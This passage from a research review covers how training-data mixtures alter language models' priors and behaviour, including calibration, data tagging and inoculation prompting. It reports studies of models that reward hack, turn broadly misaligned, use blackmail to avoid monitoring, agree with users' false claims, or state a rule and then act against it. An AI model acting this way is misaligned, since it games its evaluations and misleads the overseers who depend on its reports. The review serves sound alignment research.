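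The change extended to tasks unrelated to the questionnaire. Models trained on the "incapable" reactions answered "I don't know" to factual questions 7 to 16 percentage points more often than models trained on the "capable" ones. Without that option, the two groups' accuracy differed by no more than about two percentage points, so the gap did not reflect a difference in knowledge. On questions that both could answer correctly, the "incapable" models chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. The training data contained no factual questions, whereas the fine-tuning studies of abstention trained models with examples of abstaining or rewards for it.

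Part of this shift is a change of role, since the models were trained in the role of "an ordinary person talking with a counsellor". But 44% to 88% of the shift remained when the models were told that they were helpful assistants or told nothing. Their judgements of other people also shifted by similar amounts, even for a person who never appeared in the training data.

A further analysis suggests that the training mostly changed a prior. In one of the models, Wu and colleagues took each reply's score and subtracted the score the same reply got after a neutral prompt. The shift fell from about 22 points to 6, and it no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. Most of the effect was therefore a rise in the probability of one belief's replies regardless of the situation, much like the constant that rebalancing adds to a classifier's log-odds. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for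 such patterns of response and make no claim about experience.

### When stated beliefs and behaviour diverge

A model can also pass tests of a belief and then behave as if it didn't hold it. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a case involving reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this in reinforcement learning can become misaligned in other ways, such as by helping with harmful requests. One remedy is to tell the model during training that exploiting these flaws is acceptable in this case, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as a cheat. Jose and Stastny asked whether documents could teach the model this before reinforcement learning.

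Researchers trained an open model with 70 billion parameters on 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model adopted this view by every behavioural measure. It spoke well of reward hacking, defended this view in debate and approved of its own hacks. The researchers then trained it on 103 programming problems with faulty tests until it cheated almost every time. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without them. The documents had increased misalignment, while an instruction during training kept models close to those that never learned to cheat.

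Some of the damage was there before reinforcement learning, mainly on a test in which the model could use blackmail to avoid being monitored. Leaving out that test didn't change the overall pattern.

Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because pretraining had already linked cheating with bad character, and it is easier to add a link than to break one. To test this, they wrote documents that linked reward hacking to something unrelated, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat then made models trained on these documents give more such judgements, but had no such effect on models trained without them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also found that documents can steer later training. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which description of their intended behaviour they had trained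 on first. Jose and Stastny studied only one model and one set of problems, so it is still unclear which links documents can change.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found the same divergence in an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about a charter that sets out fair rules for choosing crews. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later required a more expensive crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with decisions that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet both versions knew the charter about equally well and were about equally likely to say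 they preferred rules to profit.

The 2% of examples could outweigh so much text because the other 98% contained no information about which motive to follow. The effect depends on the proportion of informative examples that favour a motive, and here all of them favoured profit.

In a reinforcement learning experiment, another model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues can't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them. Either way, its answers about the charter would have misled a developer about what it would do.

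### Removing toxic text

Developers have long filtered toxic web pages out of pretraining data, reasoning that a model is less likely to produce what it has rarely seen. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues found that filtered models generated less toxic text but were also worse at recognising it. A low prior for toxic text is useful in a chatbot, but a model used for moderation needs examples of insults and threats to learn how they differ from other text.

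Filters also remove text that isn't toxic, because many of them look for particular words that some dialects use in harmless ways. Dodge and colleagues reported in 2021 that the word list used to filter C4, a popular web corpus, removed documents in African American English far more often than documents in white-aligned English. Xu and colleagues found that same year that detoxified models became especially bad at predicting African American English. If a filter removes 40% of a dialect's documents and 5% of all others, the odds that a document is in that dialect fall by 37%. The filter also skews which of the dialect's documents remain, so the model learns a distorted version of how its speakers write, and adjusting the dialect's share of the data can't correct that.

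Tice and colleagues' word list was also imprecise. It removed, for example, a podcast transcript in which a guest imagined a war between humans and another intelligent species. Their filtered model gave answers closer to chance on personality tests, which they attributed to the model's poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

There is evidence for leaving some toxic text in pretraining data. In two 2025 studies cited by Tice and colleagues, one by Maini and colleagues and the other by Kenneth Li and colleagues, such text helped models represent bad outputs internally and made the final models safer. A plausible reason is that later training can suppress toxic language more precisely if the model already distinguishes it from other language. OpenAI adds that toxic text seems to help most when it comes with context, for instance in a paraphrase.

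The results for text about AI are consistent with this. Once Tice and colleagues had added aligned documents, filtering made little further difference. After post-training, the model chose misaligned answers to the textbook questions 5.9% of the time with filtering and 7.1% without it. They still think filtering is useful when the information itself is dangerous, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

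## Limiting changes to a language model's beliefs

A developer who adds stories about honest AI systems to the training data wants the assistant to be honest, but probably doesn't want it to underestimate how often other AI systems lie. A classifier's developer can often recover the real base rates by correcting its outputs, and similar corrections exist for language models. Other methods mark the altered data during training so the model can tie what it learns from that data to a particular context.

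### Dividing out a bias towards certain answers

A language model can classify text without any training for the task. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave GPT-3 a few labelled film reviews followed by a new one, and compared the probabilities of "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word. Reordering the same four examples in the prompt could change the accuracy of a small GPT-3 from 54% to 93%. The model favoured labels that appeared often or late in the prompt, and labels that are common words. When it sorted entries into 14 equally common topics, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

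These biases usually shifted all the probabilities in the same direction. For one prompt, raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%, but finding that threshold takes labelled reviews. Contextual calibration estimates the shift without them:

1. Replace the new review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label.
2. For a real review, divide each label's probability by the recorded one.
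3. Choose the label with the largest result.

In one example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. If a review scores 70% positive, dividing its odds by the odds for "N/A" gives corrected odds of 2.33/1.62 = 1.44, or a probability of 59%. With no examples in the prompt, this correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on news topics from 44% to 74%.

Zhao and colleagues point out that their goal differs from statistical calibration. Their procedure gives an empty input equal probabilities for all labels, which is right only if the labels are equally common. If 90% of a site's reviews are positive, the model should give an empty review a 90% probability of being positive. Like logit adjustment, the procedure removes the base rate along with the bias.

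An empty input such as "N/A" may not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of judging whether one text follows from another. If both texts are replaced with "N/A", they match, so the model leans towards "yes". The paper instead estimates the bias from a batch of real inputs. But when classifying reviews by sentiment, if most reviews in the batch really are positive, this method can count part of the true base rate as bias.

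For models that label images, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Logit Adjustment*, estimate the class proportions of a pretraining corpus they can't inspect. They take labelled images of each class j and average the probability that the model gives to each class i. If these averages form a matrix P, the pretraining proportions q satisfy

q = Pq

The method also works on the clinic's balanced model, which gives sick patients an average risk of 75% and healthy ones 25%. The equation becomes q = 0.75q + 0.25(1 − q), so q is 50%, the share of sick patients in the balanced training set. Zhu and colleagues subtract log q from the original model's logits. They then correct a fine-tuned version's logits for that version's training proportions and add the two sets together. This raised accuracy on a standard set of photographs by up to 1.5 percentage points. The estimate requires a fixed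 list of classes, and images of each class must look the same in the pretraining corpus as in the new data.

More recently, in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to sample from stated mathematical distributions. The models then followed unfamiliar distributions more closely, including some described in ordinary language, but some of the models became worse at arithmetic reasoning. This training helps a model reproduce a frequency it is given, but the model still needs a source for that frequency.

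Because of the same gap, none of these methods can restore a belief about the world. Suppose AI systems lie in 30% of cases of a certain kind, and new training documents lower a model's estimate from 30% to 10%. If the model also gives 10% for a case with no details, contextual calibration moves the estimate to 50%. Estimating the training proportions would at best show what the documents implied. To get back to 30%, the developer has to know the true figure, and the correction then applies only to that kind of question.

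### Temperature scaling after post-training

Dividing the logits by a temperature T can reduce the overconfidence that post-training often causes. With two possible answers, a T of 2 turns a probability of 98% into 87.5%. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) applies this method to four open models that were poorly calibrated after preference training, choosing the T that minimises the expected calibration error on validation questions.

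A single temperature may not suit every subject. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to its answer on every two-choice question, but is right on 80% of history questions and 60% of law questions. Calibrating it requires a T of 2.1 for history and 7.3 for law. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) identifies this dependence on the dataset and fine-tunes the model instead, so that one adjustment works across datasets.

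Temperature scaling also can't change which answer is the most probable. Suppose a model trained on false documents about baking cakes at 450°F gives that temperature a probability of 90% and the correct 350°F 10%. A T of 2 changes these to 75% and 25%. A higher T brings them closer together, but 450°F stays more probable.

### Tagging text by quality or source

If every piece of training text carries a tag, a model's prediction can be split into two parts:

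p(next text | context) = Σ P(tag | context) · p(next text | context, tag)

The sum runs over all tags. The first factor contains the base rate of each kind of text, and the second describes how that kind of text continues. A developer can set the tag to get the desired behaviour without changing the model's estimate of the base rates.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on text tagged for toxicity. A classifier scored each sentence, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it depending on the score. They then generated text by starting with the "good" tag. The average toxicity score of the output, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. Removing toxic documents also worked well but reduced general ability more than tagging did.

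Tagging from the start worked better than adding tags later. In a similar experiment on personal information, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half of training.

The tags did not make the models safe against hostile prompts. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, building on the most successful ones over ten rounds. The tagged model remained much less toxic than the ordinary one, but its toxicity score kept rising without clearly leveling off.

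These models also learn to predict the tags, so the probability they assign to a "bad" tag estimates how common such text is in a given context. The main experiments measured toxicity, ability and diversity, and did not compare this estimate with real frequencies. The estimate would also depend on the corpus and the developer's threshold for "bad".

Another difficulty is that users don't write tags. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) conjectures that untagged text is unfamiliar to a model trained on tagged text, which may explain some loss of ability. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, deal with this by removing the tags towards the end. They put the web address of the source before each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. These are the average scores of a 1.6-billion-parameter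 model on ten benchmarks, with no address in the prompt:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| No addresses | 55.7% |
| Addresses throughout | 50.3% |
| 90% with addresses and 10% without, mixed | 56.4% |
| Addresses for the first 90%, then none | 56.7% |

The last model matched one trained on 50% more data without addresses. Adding an address to the prompt could also steer it. It scored 61% on common-sense questions when the prompt included a trivia site's address, and 54% with the address of a forum known for offensive posts. Replacing the addresses with random strings gave the same average benchmark score, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

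Their model is trained to predict only the documents, not the addresses. Unlike Korbak and colleagues' models, it therefore isn't directly trained to estimate how common each source is. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found a related weakness with artificial grammars. Models trained with metadata were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt, where a model's priors matter most, though the gap closed with longer prompts.

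A developer could tag synthetic documents in the same way, but a tag that makes them look unreliable may not stop the model from believing them. Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of documents had little effect on how strongly models came to believe a false fact.

### Attributing a trait to an instruction

Fine-tuning data may teach a model a useful skill along with an unwanted trait. Inoculation prompting aims to limit the trait by asking for it in the training prompts and leaving that instruction out when people use the model. Two groups introduced the method under this name in October 2025.

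In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment close to rebalancing. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered other questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to only the Spanish training examples, the model reliably answered in French. The proportions in the data had not changed, but all the examples without an instruction were now French.

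The method also reduces emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in general. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this on three datasets, and the models kept the narrow behaviour they were trained on.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training changes the model less. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability p, the push to raise that word's logit is proportional to 1 − p. If the instruction raises p from 1% to 95%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

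Another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports results that mostly fit this explanation. In four of five cases, instructions that brought out the trait more strongly before training also tended to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The method reduced cheating on programming tests, among other faults, but it could be fragile. Changing one instruction from "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made it much less effective.

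Part of the benefit of inoculation prompting may come from using a fixed prompt during training, whatever its content, because the model ties its new behaviour to that prompt. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) attributes this explanation to Riché and Warncke's *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026). It can't account for the whole benefit, since Tan and colleagues found that a meaningless string did not prevent emergent misalignment.

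The trait can return when a prompt resembles the training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculated models behaved well on standard questions but misbehaved after prompts similar in form to the inoculation instruction, even ones with the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers or including written reasoning reduced this misbehavior but did not eliminate it. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* notes that Anthropic has reported using inoculation prompting to train its Claude models, but also cites evidence that the method only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning.

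O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to confine a model's misbehaviour more cleanly to one context. They added a new token to a 120-billion-parameter model's vocabulary and trained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only in the mode named by that token. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with a prompt that put it in this mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model trained without the documents. Broader misalignment fell from 41% to 17%. The method did not work reliably on a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and ordinary inoculation prompting reduced risky advice more. Here too, prompts resembling the training prompts brought back some bad behaviour.

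It is also unclear how the documents affected the model's beliefs. They claim that AI systems behave normally outside the special mode. If the model generalises from this claim, it could come to underestimate misconduct by other systems.

Suppressing a behaviour doesn't guarantee a correct belief either. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested models that had learned to agree with users' false claims about mathematics. Inoculation prompting rarely led them to reject the false claims and give the right answers.

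### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

The offset formula needs a fixed list of classes, but a language model can express one belief in many ways, such as "350°F", "177°C" or "a moderate oven", so no single logit represents it. For tasks that require written answers, Zhao and colleagues correct only the first token's probabilities.

Applying the formula also requires the class proportions, which for a language model depend on how it groups documents. In Tice and colleagues' corpus, the synthetic stories made up about 1% of the text and other material about AI roughly 9%. If the model groups the stories with all of that material, they make up about a tenth of the group. If it groups them only with existing stories about the same kind of decision, and those were 0.01% of the original corpus, the synthetic stories make up 99% of the group. The developer knows the mixture weight,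 but not which of these proportions the model responds to.

Counting documents would not be enough even if the grouping were known. In a classifier's training data, two copies of a record count exactly twice as much as one, but two sets of documents of equal size can have very different effects on a language model's beliefs. Slocum and colleagues found that documents implanted a false fact much better when they stated it directly and agreed with one another, while realism mattered much less.

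Finally, training can affect topics that are absent from the added data. Adding more sick patients to the clinic model's training data doesn't alter a separate model for another disease, but a language model uses the same weights for all its answers. Tan and colleagues produced some emergent misalignment by training GPT-4.1 only to express odd tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos.

The share of the data is a poor predictor of this spread. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. When the prompt asked for answers formatted like code, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. The format of the prompt mattered far more than the share of insecure code, so a developer who tested only standard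 questions would have missed the problem.

### A worked test for a changed mixture

Since no formula gives the size of the change, a developer has to measure it. The following test is an illustration with invented numbers.

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to admit its mistakes and plans to add documents in which AI systems do so. The developer also has records of 1,000 mistakes by other AI systems, which admitted 40% of them. The test has five steps:

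1. Train copies of the model with the new documents at 0%, 0.1%, 1% and 5% of the mixture. Fill the rest of the 5% with neutral documents by the same generator, so that every copy gets the same amount of synthetic text.
2. Give all copies the same post-training, and repeat each run with several random seeds.
3. Ask each copy how likely it is to admit a mistake in a given task, then run it on such tasks and count how often it does.
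4. Show it the recorded cases with the outcomes removed, and ask how likely the other system was to admit the mistake.
5. Repeat the questions in different wordings, with and without telling the model that it is an AI assistant, and in contexts that resemble the added documents.

| Share of new documents | Own conduct: predicted | Own conduct: observed | Other systems: predicted | Other systems: observed |
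|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 45% | 42% | 40% |
| 0.1% | 62% | 60% | 45% | 40% |
| 1% | 85% | 82% | 58% | 40% |
| 5% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 40% |

Training changes the correct answer about the assistant's own conduct but not about that of other systems. At a share of 5%, the assistant admits twice as many mistakes as before and predicts its own conduct fairly well, but it overstates the honesty of other systems by 35 percentage points. If it gives every recorded case involving those systems the same probability, its Brier score rises from 0.240 to 0.363. A developer might prefer the 0.1% share, which improves the assistant's conduct by 15 points and shifts its estimate for other systems by only 3.

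The developer should also compare different kinds of mistake. Suppose other systems admit 20%, 40% and 60% of their mistakes of three kinds, and the model predicts 53%, 75% and 87%. All three predictions are too high by about 1.5 in log-odds, so the developer could correct them by subtracting a constant from the model's log-odds, as with a rebalanced classifier. If the errors differed in log-odds, no single constant would correct all three. The test should also include questions on unrelated topics, with known frequencies, to detect effects there.

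Published studies cover parts of this test. Tice and colleagues asked about the assistant's own conduct, mainly using a single share of the data. Dubiński and colleagues varied the share of harmful data and, in one experiment, also checked the model's knowledge. In that experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers to some questions about the sea but did as well as the original model on a test of common misconceptions. That test is scored by correct answers, so it could miss a change in the model's probabilities.

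A developer could take questions about the world from studies of implanted facts. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses open questions and also shows models a true and a false account, asking which is more likely. The developer would have to ask for probabilities instead. Baldelli and colleagues compare a model's outputs with known frequencies, but those frequencies come from the prompt. None of these studies collects probabilities about both the assistant and the world at several training-data shares and scores them against observed frequencies.
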